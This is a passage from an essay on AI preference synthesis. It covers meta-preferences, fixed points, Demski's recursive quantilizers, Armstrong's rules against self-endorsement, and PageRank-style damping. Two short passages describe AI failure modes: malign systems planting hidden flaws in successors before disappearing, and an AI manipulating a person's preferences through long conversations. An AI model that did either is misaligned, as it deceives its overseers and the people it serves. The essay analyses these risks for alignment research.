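Charlie Steiner calls the general form of this approach the "generator camp." It treats each level of meta-preferences as producing the level below. For example, a smoker's view of how strict to be with himself produces his attitude to the craving, a further view produces that strictness, and so on without end. The camp escapes the regress by noticing that the same mind computes every level. Instead of an infinite list of preferences, a procedure then needs one model of the person that stays roughly the same when used to judge and correct itself.

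Steiner adds that the fixed point should preferably judge easy cases somewhat as a human would. This addition is sensible, and it implies that self-ratification is not enough. He thinks there is a very good case for the generator approach, but he prefers to treat higher levels as patches, meaning corrections to the object level that quickly become small.

The infinite tower of preferences about preferences is at least free of contradiction. Pivato (2024), in *Universal recursive preference structures*, models an agent by her type, which encodes her preferences. Each type ranks combinations of an outcome and a type. For example, a smoker of one type might rank abstaining without the craving above abstaining with it, and both above smoking. Pivato proves that a universal structure of this kind exists, and that every other one fits into it in exactly one way. The theorem shows that preferences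 about preferences can form a single well-defined object, but it doesn't determine which type the smoker should try to become.

### Learning normativity

The most technical version of the view comes from the alignment researcher Abram Demski. In *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020), he asks how a machine could learn correct behaviour when no source of information about it is wholly reliable. He models the problem on language, since children learn correct English from speakers who make slips, rules with exceptions and teachers who are sometimes mistaken, all of which carry information about correct usage without defining it.

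A designer who can't write down a person's values can have a machine learn them, but must then specify how it should learn. If the designer can't do that either, the machine can learn how to learn, but the designer must then specify how it should do that. Demski thinks each step back gains something but leaves the same problem one level up. He proposes combining all the levels in a single learner that applies what it learns at one level to the others.

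He also wants people to be able to criticise any part of the system's reasoning, including the part that handles criticism. A separate supervising level would be simpler to build, but nothing would correct the supervisor. If no part of the system is exempt from judgement, the system has to judge itself, and this leads him to fixed points.

In a comment under *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), Demski notes that the system's hypotheses would include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so support for a hypothesis can depend on support for that same hypothesis. This is again a form of self-endorsement. New evidence that strengthened some hypotheses would then also raise or lower support for others that those hypotheses count for or against. He says it is quite unclear how this should work, and that it seems to break Bayes' law, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the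 light of evidence.

### Recursive quantilization, step by step

Demski's first attempt at such a system builds on the quantilizer, a device that optimises only mildly. It needs a source of mostly safe options, a rule for scoring them and a fraction. It ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose the source yields 1,000 plans and the fraction is 1 per cent. The quantilizer picks one of the top ten. If at most one plan in 100,000 from the source is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic plan is at most 0.00001/0.01, or one in 1,000. Using a smaller fraction improves the scores but increases the risk.

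The source and the scoring rule might themselves be faulty, so Demski has the system learn those too. In the revised version, which he set out in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), the options are question-answering systems. Each can answer ordinary questions, and each can also propose a scoring rule and a source of further systems. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Humans supply the first source of candidate systems and the first scoring rule.
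2. A quantilizer picks from the best-scoring candidates, which gives a new mix of systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems from this mix independently, takes the scoring rule from one and the source from the other, and quantilizes again.
4. It repeats the third step until a further round leaves the mix unchanged.

The final mix is a fixed point. Its members, when they choose their successors, choose more of the same.

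This resembles the rotating judgeship in the earlier example, except that each new system depends on two judges instead of one. With two judges, a start halfway between two others need not lead to a result halfway between theirs, as it would with one. Demski compares this to flipping a biased coin twice to see whether the flips differ. If the coin lands heads 10 per cent of the time, the flips differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, as they do for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. But if one of these two coins is chosen at random for each flip, the chance of heads is 0.5 and the flips differ half the time. A designer torn between two starting points therefore can't work out what a blend would do by averaging their results.

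Demski warned that his first version would have many "crazy fixed points". It was also vulnerable at the start, because malign systems in the first mix could choose successors that looked innocent but contained dangerous flaws, and then disappear. Criticism of the final mix would not apply to them, because they would no longer be in it.

The revised version partly fixes this problem. The first step takes human feedback literally, so it can rule out candidates that misbehave and candidates that fail to penalise misbehaviour in others. Later rounds may interpret the feedback more loosely, as their members come to understand what people meant. No system scores itself, because its judge is drawn independently.

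That last safeguard has the same gap as Armstrong's ban on self-endorsement. A hundred systems that share a bias can give one another high scores without any of them scoring itself. Preventing this depends on the quality of the first step.

Demski acknowledges that a single quantilizer limits risk but repetition loosens the limit. If each round multiplied the risk by 100, as in the example above, a chance of one in 100,000 would become one in 1,000, then one in ten, and after a third round there would be no limit. He hopes that better scoring rules could cut the risk faster than repetition adds to it, though he has no proof. One suggestion in the comments is to require each round to halve the chance of catastrophe. The total risk would then stay below twice that of the first round, however many rounds followed. But the systems in the earlier rounds would have to estimate that chance, and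 one bad estimate could invalidate the guarantee.

He also expects many value systems to be as internally consistent as the intended one and to attract the process from as wide a range of starting points. Most random candidates would then lead to the wrong value system. Catastrophes would be more common in the source than the fraction allows for, so the bound would be greater than one and offer no protection. By the end of the post he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong tool for the agenda, although he does not give up the agenda.

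### The coherent Caligula

The bad fixed points described so far come from the process of synthesizing preferences. In 1999, in a discussion of Korsgaard, the philosopher Allan Gibbard described one that doesn't need such a process. His Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows the facts, reasons without error, and approves of his own desires.

In the earlier model, Caligula is a single value that gives its whole unit of endorsement to itself, and he is wholehearted in Frankfurt's sense. Extrapolating his volition wouldn't correct him. It corrects the murderous Fred because Fred wishes to be free of hatred, and Caligula has no such wish. Humanity's combined volition would still stop Caligula, since Yudkowsky counts other people's opposition and wants agreement to be easier to block than to create. A synthesis of Caligula's preferences alone would leave that opposition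 out.

Sharon Street accepts the result. She defends Humean constructivism, the view that people's reasons are whatever follows from the values they already have, and she discusses such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Street holds that a truly coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. She thinks this shocks us mainly because we picture actual tyrants, who have friends, fears and moments of shame, so we rightly sense that they are going wrong by some standard of their own. In her view, someone with none of these would be more like an alien than a human being. His reasons would give the rest of us no reason to put up with him, and we would have every reason to lock him up. A commenter on exapologist's philosophy blog (2013) adds that part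 of Street's reply is a request to set certain linguistic intuitions aside. The commenter finds her view appealing but counts these coherent eccentrics among its potential difficulties.

Those who disagree with Street deny that Caligula could be fully coherent. Korsgaard answered a similar case, G. A. Cohen's Mafioso, who lives by a code of strength and honour. She grants that his code gives him obligations of a kind. But she argues that reflection has its own rule, to continue until no further question remains, and that a Mafioso who followed it would find that he had to value humanity. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that to call something a reason is to suppose that all fully rational people would come to want it. If Smith is right, Caligula's failure to agree with the others is evidence either that he isn't fully rational or that there are no such reasons.

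Caligula's defenders can reply that these arguments build morality into the definition of coherence. Gibbard and Street reject Korsgaard's step from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours, and Caligula seems able to reject it too without contradicting himself. Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* defends a version of Street's constructivism that gives a larger role to the shared history in which moralities develop, and adds a coherentist module. Caligula is already fully coherent, so if anything in this version counts against him, it must be the shared history, which isn't limited to what he endorses.

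Street's position is easier to accept in preference synthesis than it first seems, because finding out what someone wants is separate from deciding whether to help them get it. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in Fred's case when he says that he would not murder Steve whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, and that he is asking only whether doing so would count as helping Fred. An AI could report Caligula's values accurately and refuse to serve them, but the refusal would rest on someone else's values.

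Real people are more mixed than Caligula, and the procedure can make them worse. Take a man whose enjoyment of cruelty has a starting weight of 0.7 and whose pity has 0.3. If the cruelty endorses only itself while the pity splits its endorsement evenly between the two, the pity halves each round and is below 0.01 after five. The procedure has turned a divided man into something like Gibbard's Caligula. Now suppose he is ashamed of the cruelty, so the cruelty splits its endorsement evenly and the pity endorses only itself. After five rounds the cruelty has fallen to about 0.02. Whether the procedure makes him better or worse depends on which value splits its endorsement.

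### Where the process starts

Steiner raised a version of this worry with Demski, saying he was not sure that a fixed point helps much unless the starting point is already benign, in quite a strong sense. Jérémy, reviewing the agenda with two colleagues in 2021, similarly said that a single level that accepts criticism of itself does stop the regress, but the outcome depends heavily on the initial assumptions, and nothing guarantees that all such processes reach the same conclusions.

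Benign starting weights are not enough, as the woman's case showed. The whole initial state has to be benign, including its way of judging. Demski thinks of the benign initial states as a region. A process that starts inside it corrects its errors and improves, while one that starts outside drifts towards something else. He expects very little human input to produce nonsense, and a moderate amount to carry a high risk of systems that are capable and malign. He expects the process to end well whatever else happens only if there is enough human input, and he can't say how much is enough.

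In his answer to Steiner, he grants most of the objection. He agrees that we should be sceptical of simply taking a fixed point, and says we want consistency that results from sufficiently humanlike deliberation. On this view, the approval that matters is largely that of the person who begins the process. He suggests limiting how often a question can lead to further questions, or giving the process some chance of stopping at each step. Every judgement would then rest on a finite chain of steps that begins with a person, so a set of values could no longer be supported by its own approval alone. The design might still contain an exact fixed point, but the system would learn about values gradually. He admits that recursive quantilization probably isn't gradual enough.

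If the process has a one-in-five chance of stopping before each round, the woman's friends keep a weight of 0.30 on average, whereas unlimited rounds would leave them with nothing. With a one-in-two chance, they keep 0.60. Her starting weights now have a permanent effect, which seems a clear improvement. But someone has to choose between one in five and one in two, and her values as described so far don't determine which. If the designer chooses, he decides how much her friends count, and the appeal to her own scrutiny was supposed to make that kind of outside authority unnecessary.

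## The view that preferences should not be allowed to support themselves

A designer who has to decide how long a person's values may keep revising themselves could also forbid any preference from adding to its own weight. Stuart Armstrong's designs rest on this idea. From his early posts on meta-preferences to his 2019 design, he tried several restrictions meant to stop any preference from gaining weight by endorsing itself, while still letting a person's meta-preferences change the synthesis. Each restriction blocks some routes to self-support and leaves others open.

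### Why self-consistency is not enough

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong calls self-consistency a local condition. A value system meets it if it endorses itself by its own standards, which need not resemble the person's original ones. A process that stops only when it reaches such a system can therefore end up arbitrarily far from the values the person started with.

Armstrong's example is a man who wants to be more compassionate. Once he becomes that person, he wants to extend his compassion further. After some steps he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he removes humans because of the damage they can do to mountains. Each version approves of the next, though the original man would presumably be appalled by the last. Armstrong doesn't object to the first step. He thinks your ideal self is pretty close to you, but your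 ideal self's ideal self's ideal self may be very different.

Self-consistency is also easy for someone who cares about one simple thing, and trivial for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. A search for consistent values will therefore tend towards simple ones, and Armstrong fears that it will discard preferences that matter to the person. He also counts convergence against the search, because if people with very different values all end up with the same ones, the process has discarded most of what distinguished them. This happened in the example of the woman torn between her friends (A) and the rule that only tradition counts (R), where R ended with all the weight from every starting point.

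This last argument depends on whether there are moral truths to find. If there are, convergence might be a sign of correction. Two people who make different mistakes adding up a column of figures will reach the same total if they keep checking, and they lose nothing of value when their differences disappear. Armstrong is not a moral realist, so for him there is no correct answer to converge on, and a synthesis has only the details of a person's preferences to work with.

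He does want the result to be consistent. If someone would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse, the order of the offers determines which dessert she ends up with. Preferences like these drift, unlike a utility function. But he also wants the result to stay fairly close to where the person began. The starting person can't veto changes, because some of her preferences will rest on false beliefs and have to change.

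This is why Armstrong prefers adequacy to elegance. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he complains that people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some produce a complete theory that ignores most of what people value, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Others thoroughly analyse a tiny part of the problem, as in the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley. An adequate synthesis can use clumsy rules as long as it avoids disaster and respects the person's strong values.

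*On the limits of idealized values* supports part of this with a different argument. It argues that, without certain strong empirical assumptions, asking what an idealised version of someone would value does not supply a privileged standard. People can choose how much authority to give the outputs of various processes. If so, a fixed point has no authority merely for being one. But the starting values have no automatic authority either, so Armstrong needs a reason to stay near them. He thinks the danger of losing valuable preferences far outweighs anything a simpler or more elegant result could gain.

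### The wish for a simple moral system

Armstrong's example of self-support is the preference "I want a simple moral system". It is itself simple, so a procedure that follows it by giving simple preferences more weight will also give more weight to this preference, even though it doesn't mention itself.

Letting a preference endorse itself can also change the weights of other preferences. Suppose a person's wish for simplicity has a weight of 20 and endorses every simple preference at 0.5, and the same person has a preference never to lie, with a weight of 10. If the wish cannot endorse itself, it raises the preference against lying by 10, to 20. If it can, it grows to 40 over many rounds, as the manager's gut feeling did, and the preference against lying ends at 30. The person's loyalties to particular people gain nothing, because no short rule describes them.

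She may have good reasons for wanting simplicity, perhaps that complicated moral systems give people too many excuses. But those reasons are already part of why the wish has a weight of 20. Increasing the weight from 20 to 40 adds no further reason.

Armstrong notes that "I want complexity in my values" is itself a simple preference, so it can undermine itself. If it starts with a weight of 20 and lowers every simple preference, including itself, with a factor of −0.5, it settles at about 13. With a factor of −1, it never settles. It falls to 0, where it no longer lowers itself, so it returns to 20 and the cycle repeats. He expects that methods for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what, can deal with such paradoxes. A preference that strengthens itself is more troublesome in practice because no contradiction reveals the problem.

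The wish for simplicity is a realistic example. Armstrong describes total utilitarians, who believe the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and who feel that even a small departure from this view is bad. They would strongly prefer the pure theory to a mixture of 99.99 per cent of it and 0.01 per cent of something else. The two differ by almost nothing in a weighted sum, so the sum misses what these people care about. But giving them what they want means letting the wish for simplicity remove all competing preferences.

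### Setting self-endorsement to zero

Armstrong's 2018 ban on self-endorsement, meant to avoid what he calls the most obvious self-referential problem, keeps the wish for simplicity at 20.

For the woman with traditional friends, the ban stops A's share from shrinking towards zero. In the version of the model that keeps the starting weights, A starts at 0.9 and R at 0.1. R no longer receives any weight from itself, but it still receives half of A's 0.9, which brings it to 0.55. A stays at 0.9. These weights are a fixed point, at which A has 0.62 of the total and R has 0.38.

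A drawback of the ban is that it also stops preferences from counting against themselves. Someone who feels strongly that strong feelings deserve less trust would presumably accept that this applies to that feeling too, but the ban stops the feeling from reducing its own weight. A designer could ban only positive self-endorsements, but would then have to deal with preferences that swing back and forth, like the wish for complexity.

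The larger problem is that preferences can support each other. A person who wants a simple moral system may also want moral rules short enough to remember. Both preferences are simple, so each supports the other without needing to support itself.

### Averaging over every order

Armstrong's second rule in the 2018 post deals with circles of this kind. It puts all the person's values in a line. The value at the front keeps its starting weight, and each later value gains or loses weight according to the endorsements it receives from the values ahead of it, though its weight cannot fall below zero. Influence passes only from earlier values to later ones, so it can never return to the value it came from. Any one order would favour some values over others, so the method averages the results over every possible order. Armstrong says of this part that "there is no real insight here", and he offers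 it only as an adequate solution.

For the value in position k, the rule is:

adjusted wₖ = wₖ + e₁ₖ × adjusted w₁ + e₂ₖ × adjusted w₂ + …

The sum is over the values ahead of value k, eⱼₖ is the endorsement that value j gives to value k, and any negative result becomes zero. Armstrong describes the additions as adjusted endorsements, which implies that each value ahead counts at its adjusted weight rather than its starting weight.

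The method works well on the manager's two gut feelings, which start at 20 and endorse each other at 0.5. Whichever comes first stays at 20, and the other rises to 30. Each comes first in half of the orders, so both average 25, compared with 40 under repeated rounds. The calculation also always finishes. With full endorsements of 1, repeated rounds would raise both feelings without limit, while averaging gives 30.

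In larger groups, mutual endorsement can increase weights much more. For example, ten preferences might fully endorse one another, each with a starting weight of only 0.1 on Armstrong's scale of 0 to 100. In any given order, the first keeps its weight of 0.1, the second gains the first's 0.1 and reaches 0.2, and the third gains both of those weights and reaches 0.4. The weight keeps doubling, so the tenth reaches 51.2. The ten are interchangeable, so averaging over all the orders gives each a weight of about 10.2, roughly a hundred times what it started with. Their combined weight is about 102, slightly more than the maximum for a single preference. This happens even though no preference endorses itself and, within each order, influence passes only from earlier preferences to later ones.

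If the values ahead counted at their starting weights instead, the average would be 0.55. That is much less alarming, but if mutual approval is no reason for extra weight, it is still more than five times too high.

The strength of the endorsements matters as well as the size of the group. If each endorsement has a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, the ten preferences have an average weight of about 1.1. If each preference had only one unit of endorsement to divide among the other nine, the average would be about 0.17, and no group of any size could raise its average weight by more than about 72 per cent. The averaging is therefore much safer when each preference can give only a limited amount of endorsement, which is a reason to consider a cap.

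The method also weakens endorsements that were never part of a circle. For example, the manager's unease about certain applicants has a weight of 30, and her wish to be rid of it is stronger. The wish removes the unease completely if it comes first, but the unease keeps its full weight if the order is reversed. The average is 15, so she keeps half of a feeling she wholly rejects. If the procedure recorded her wish as two separate wishes, each strong enough to remove the unease, the unease would keep its weight only when it came before both. That happens in a third of the orders, so its average would fall to 10. The result again depends on how finely the procedure divides her preferences.

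Armstrong's method offers a way around this, because a value can also act directly on a reward, meaning the scoring of outcomes that a preference favours, and order does not matter there. The manager's wish would keep its full force if it were recorded in that form. The designer then has to decide whether each meta-preference is aimed at another preference or at what that preference favours, and people rarely make the difference clear in ordinary speech.

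### Endorsing only what lies below

In 2019 Armstrong replaced the averaging with a fixed order in which each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the result as working down from the top level. A single pass of this kind settles the smoker's case. It reduces his wish not to want cigarettes before applying that wish to his craving, so it immediately gives the weights that the earlier method took two rounds to reach. The manager's wish also regains its full force, because it ranks above her unease.

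The woman's friendships fare better under this rule than under any of the others. Caring about her friends (A) is an object-level preference and the rule about tradition (R) is a meta-preference, so A's support for R runs upwards, which Armstrong's design excludes. R can't support itself either. A therefore keeps its weight of 0.9 and R keeps its 0.1, except that R can still reduce the weight of friendships that tradition disapproves of.

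If preferences can't support those at higher levels, they can't count against them either, yet people often learn that a principle is wrong by seeing what it would require. A man who believes in strict impartiality may realise that it would require him to treat his sick daughter like any other child, and think less of the principle. Under the level rule, his love for her keeps its weight but can't reduce the principle's, and the principle continues to reduce the weight of his other attachments.

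A partial remedy is to express the criticism one level higher. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early post of Armstrong's, gives the example of the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waitress remembers that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people want to avoid choosing this way, so they have a meta-preference that a choice between two things should not depend on a third. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake violates it, because she would have taken a smaller slice if somebody else had already taken the largest. Her manners are reasonable, and a meta-meta-preference can exempt them from the consistency requirement.

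The father could likewise have a third-level preference that principles count for less when they conflict with love for one's children. It is hard to tell whether he has this preference or the designer is supplying it for him, because people who change their minds about a principle rarely do so by applying a theory of when principles should give way.

In the early post, higher-level preferences overrode all lower-level ones, so a weak third-level preference could override a strong second-level one. Armstrong had dropped this rule by 2019, when he allowed a strong object-level preference to persist despite a weak meta-preference against it.

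The level rule fails if the same preference can appear on more than one level, because the loop remains in the form of copies that support one another. The manager's feeling that gut feelings deserve more trust could apply to her first reactions, to her views about those reactions, and to her views about those views. If the procedure puts a copy on each level, the top copy has a weight of 20, the next has 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30, and the ones below have 35 and 37.5, the same figures that the self-endorsing feeling reached round by round. A reader commenting under *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* proposed a hierarchy with duplicated values and noted that n levels give the same result as n rounds of applying the endorsements to each value directly. As more levels are added, the weights may settle or may alternate between odd and even levels.

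A long hierarchy can also inflate weights without copies or loops. If ten different preferences of weight 0.1 sit on ten levels, and each fully endorses everything below it, the weights double on the way down, as they did in the line of ten. The lowest preference ends with a weight of 51.2, even though no preference supports itself. A rule against self-support therefore can't guarantee that the result stays close to the starting weights, which is what Armstrong wanted from it.

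Limiting the number of levels helps with long chains. The early post allows only four, from preferences up to meta-meta-meta-preferences, because of possible problems with convergence. With four levels, the lowest preference in the chain would have 0.8 instead of 51.2. The limit helps much less against copies. The manager's gut feeling reaches 37.5 on the fourth level, and even without the limit it could never have passed 40.

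### Applying the endorsements once

A designer could also ignore levels and apply every endorsement once, using the starting weights. Two preferences that support each other would then each gain from the other's starting weight, but not from the increase they had just caused in the other.

For groups whose members start at 0.1 and fully endorse one another but not themselves, the two methods give these weights per member:

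| Members | One round | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 5,243 |

The averaging is stricter for groups of up to four, and the single round is stricter for groups of five or more. With one round, each member's influence grows only in proportion to the group's size. That is still too much if the members are ten phrasings of one opinion, since each phrasing gets ten times its starting weight.

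Stopping after one round prevents feedback but does little for the woman's friends. In the original one-unit model, R still rose from 0.1 to 0.55 in the first round, and all of that gain came from A. A heavy value can therefore lose half its weight before any feedback begins. That transfer is a problem for someone who wants the result to stay near the starting weights, but not for someone who objects only to self-support.

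It also leaves corrections unfinished. The smoker's craving stops at 20, but working down through the levels gives 25, which also accounts for his preference for being less hard on himself.

### Short questions and long arguments

Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals limit the questions that an AI may ask to find the preferences and their starting weights, before any calculation begins. The similar name makes them easy to confuse with a single round, which limits the calculation itself.

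The restriction matters because all the other rules take the starting weights as given. If an AI spends an evening talking to the woman about the wisdom of her ancestors, her respect for tradition may end up with a weight of 60 instead of 10, and a ban on loops won't correct that. The danger is greatest when the AI also pursues the utility function it is working out, since it then has a reason to steer her towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran point to extensive evidence that people construct their preferences through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them. If they are right, some of the preferences an AI finds in a long conversation will have been created by that conversation.

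In the 2018 post, Armstrong tried to handle this by averaging a preference's weight over possible futures in which the person reflects on it without undue influence from the AI. He admitted that the choice of futures was vitally important and that he had not settled it. By 2019 he was relying instead on short questions called one-step hypotheticals. Such a question may ask about something remote from a person's life, such as living in space with her family, but it must not require a long description that could sway her, and it should leave her state of mind roughly unchanged. An answer that comes directly from one mental picture counts as a simple preference, and the procedure has to distinguish it from an answer she reaches through a chain of reasoning.

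Armstrong would allow questions about extreme cases, such as heaven and hell or what to do if plants were conscious, but would generally give the answers less weight. A conscious plant might not be a plant in the usual sense, so the AI would learn little from a quick answer about it. He admits that giving these answers less weight imposes the designer's doubt on someone who may feel none.

A meta-preference that satisfies the restriction can still undo it. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Armstrong observes that many meta-preferences are conditional. People want to accept a philosophical position if someone brings them a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. A short question can elicit "I want to believe whatever convinces me", which sounds like ordinary open-mindedness. Yet an AI that acted on it could present the long argument after all and count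 the conclusion as the person's own preference. The argument might even conclude that she should trust such arguments more than she does, and her preference for trusting them would then support itself.

Armstrong's answer is to accept a conditional preference only if its condition can be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate anyone. This blocks the long argument. But he adds in the same post that whether we call a preference conditional is often a matter of taste. If someone finds chocolate delicious, "I love chocolate" and "I love delicious things" express nearly the same preference. Similarly, "I want to hold the correct moral view" isn't worded as a conditional, but an AI could treat it as permission to investigate at length which view the person would accept as correct. The designer therefore has to look at what a preference would allow an AI to do, which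 its wording doesn't reliably show.

He also suggests that "believe whatever convinces me" might cancel itself out, since many incompatible theories can sound convincing. That would require the AI to consider all of them evenly rather than present only one.

His suggestion to give conditional preferences more weight if they fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be brings back the original problem. It helps to separate settled convictions from passing whims, but fitting a story means agreeing with the person's other preferences, and if those also gain weight by fitting the story, the preferences form an endorsement loop. The manager's trust in her gut feelings would gain weight this way, because it fits her very consistent story of herself as a person of sound instincts.

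The restriction to short questions has its own drawback. Someone may need to read a whole book about farming before she understands what she thinks about eating meat. Armstrong's synthesis aims at her preferences at or around one moment, so it mostly misses what she would learn from the book until she has read it. The restriction may still be worth accepting for an AI that will soon have great power over her life. She can read the book herself, and the AI can ask her again afterwards.

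### When the rules could be relaxed

Armstrong doesn't think the restrictions have to be permanent. He would let meta-preferences decide much more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reaches a result and doesn't artificially boost some preferences through feedback. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he says working through the example made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine preferences than the one he had been using.

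Reaching a result is the easier condition to meet. Averaging over orders always reaches one, as does any method that stops after a fixed number of steps. Repeated rounds do not reach a result when endorsements are large enough to grow without limit, or when two values keep exchanging their weights.

The condition about feedback depends on the word "artificially", which Armstrong doesn't define. Preferences often support one another for good reasons. A woman who values honesty and friendship may have found that honest friendships last longer and that friends make it easier to be honest. If each value deserves somewhat more weight because of the other, some mutual support is legitimate, and the level rule is too strict because it would allow at most one of the two to endorse the other.

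One possible test is to split a preference in two and see whether the total weight changes. If a procedure records the woman's respect for tradition as both "I respect tradition" and "I respect what has been handed down", nothing about her has changed, so any increase in the total weight is artificial. Averaging over orders fails this test badly, and so does a single round. The first step of Armstrong's 2019 design, which groups similar preferences together, would help both methods pass. Ten phrasings of one opinion would become one preference, and the ban on self-endorsement would then apply to it.

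Grouping can't deal with ten preferences that really are different. A strict tradition may have views on food, dress, marriage, work, money and much else, each of which supports the others as part of a single way of life. Merging them would lose differences that matter, since the woman might give up the rules on dress and keep those on marriage, but leaving them separate would let them increase one another's weight. Few people's values support one another this closely, but the restrictions were meant to control those that do.

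### Whether the choice of rules matters

All of these rules contain arbitrary choices. People's preferences don't come with numbered levels, and there is no principled reason to stop at meta-meta-meta-preferences. A reader of the 2018 post found it hard to assess because there are countless ways to formalise human values and Armstrong had mostly presented the results of his choices without his reasons. He replied that not all of his choices had deep justifications, because he was aiming for an adequate result. This is a problem for the whole approach. If a fixed point is suspect because it depends on accidents, a result that depends on how a designer numbered the levels seems no better.

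Armstrong replies that the choices should not matter much. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he says that if a small change in the method would lead to disaster, the whole approach has gone wrong. His example is a person evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average. A powerful AI working from a 50/50 mixture would create a very different world from one working from 45/55, and each world would rate very badly by the standard of the other mixture. But the person was never divided in exactly those proportions, so if one world is acceptable to her, the other should be too, provided that both take account of the rest of her preferences. He expects such choices to change the outcome a great deal but to have little effect on how good it is.

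This is a reasonable standard, and a designer can apply it by running several methods on the same person and comparing the results. The table below gives the shares of the total weight for the woman with traditional friends. The first two rows use the one-unit model, and the others keep the starting weights.

| Rule | Friends (A) | Tradition (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rounds, self-endorsement allowed | 0 | 1 |
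| One round, self-endorsement allowed | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| No self-endorsement | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| No self-endorsement, averaged over both orders | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Endorsements only downwards | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Unlimited rounds lead to a life in which her friends count for nothing, which she would call a disaster. The other rules give different answers about whether to visit a sick friend on a day reserved for family, since a single round favours staying at home and the rest favour going. She might be unhappy with one of these answers, but under each of these rules both her friends and her tradition still count, and a longer illness or a less important family occasion could change the decision. Armstrong's reply holds up to this point.

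It doesn't hold for the way a procedure divides her preferences. Suppose A gives R no support, so that R's 0.1 is the only weight on tradition's side, and the method averages over all orders. Tradition ends with 0.1 of the total if it is recorded as one preference, 0.41 if it is recorded as five preferences of 0.02 that fully endorse one another, and 0.92 if it is recorded as ten such preferences of 0.01, which leaves her friends with 0.08. Her values are the same in all three cases. By Armstrong's own standard, something is wrong with a method that nearly eliminates her friendships because of how her preferences were recorded.

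## The view that meta-preferences should count only up to a limit

A designer who can't control how finely a procedure divides someone's preferences can still limit how much depends on the division. The limit is a cap, c, on the share of the final weights that endorsements can decide, and the starting weights decide the rest. In the one-unit model, where each value splits one unit of endorsement among all the values, each round then follows this rule:

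new wⱼ = (1 − c) × starting wⱼ + c × (w₁E₁ⱼ + w₂E₂ⱼ + …)

The bracketed term is the endorsement that value j receives from all the values at their current weights. Endorsements have no effect if c is 0. Setting c to 1 gives the unrestricted model, in which the woman's care for her friends (A) lost all its weight to the rule that only tradition counts (R). On this view, c should lie between 0 and 1.

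### What the cap guarantees

With c at 0.5, A keeps half of its starting weight of 0.9 whatever happens. It also gets half of the endorsement it receives, which comes only from itself and equals half its current weight. Each round therefore gives A 0.45 plus a quarter of its current weight:

| Round | A | R |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.619 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.395 |
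| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 |

For any cap below 1, A ends at 0.9 × (1 − c)/(1 − 0.5c):

| Cap (c) | A's final weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

No value can fall below (1 − c) times its starting weight, because the endorsement it receives can't be negative. This protects A even when the procedure records the woman's preferences badly. Suppose the procedure lists her tradition as ten preferences that endorse only one another and, because A has no view about them, splits A's unit evenly among all eleven values. With c at 0.5, A ends at 0.47 instead of 0.60. With a hundred preferences instead of ten, A would end at 0.452, and it could never fall below 0.45.

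The cap also guarantees exactly one fixed point for any given starting weights. Suppose we apply one round to two different sets of current weights and measure the difference between the sets by adding up the gaps, value by value. The starting weights contribute the same amount to both sets, so they add nothing to the difference. The endorsements can move the difference from one value to another but can't enlarge it, because each value gives out exactly one unit. The rule then multiplies it by c, so the total difference after the round is at most c times what it was before.

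There can therefore be at most one fixed point. If there were two, a round would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them would stay the same, but each round has to shrink it. The same shrinking makes repeated rounds converge. This is an instance of the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *FairRARI* (2026) applies to a web-page ranking method that also adjusts the scores each round to meet a fairness requirement.

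Cycles disappear too. With c at 0.5, the weights of spontaneity and discipline no longer alternate between 0.7 and 0.3. Spontaneity's weight goes from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, and settles at about 0.57.

These guarantees depend on limiting the total endorsement each preference can give. Without that limit, ten preferences that each fully endorse the other nine would multiply their weights by nine every round, so the process would settle only if c were below one-ninth. *PureRank* (Masuyama, 2025) gives the general condition for Katz centrality, an older measure of importance in networks that doesn't limit endorsements this way: the damping factor times the network's largest growth rate must be below 1.

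A cap is equivalent to Demski's suggestion of giving the process some chance of stopping at each step. If the process has no cap but continues with probability c before each round, the average weights when it stops are exactly the fixed point under a cap of c. This is why a one-in-two chance of stopping also left the woman's friends with 0.60. The process runs for c/(1 − c) rounds on average, so a cap of 0.5 corresponds to one round of reflection and a cap of 0.9 to nine.

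### The damping factor in PageRank

Web search has used a limit of this kind since the 1990s. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes PageRank, the method behind Google's early search results, using an idealised surfer who moves around the web at random. The surfer follows a link from the current page with probability c, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random. A page's rank is the share of time the surfer spends there.

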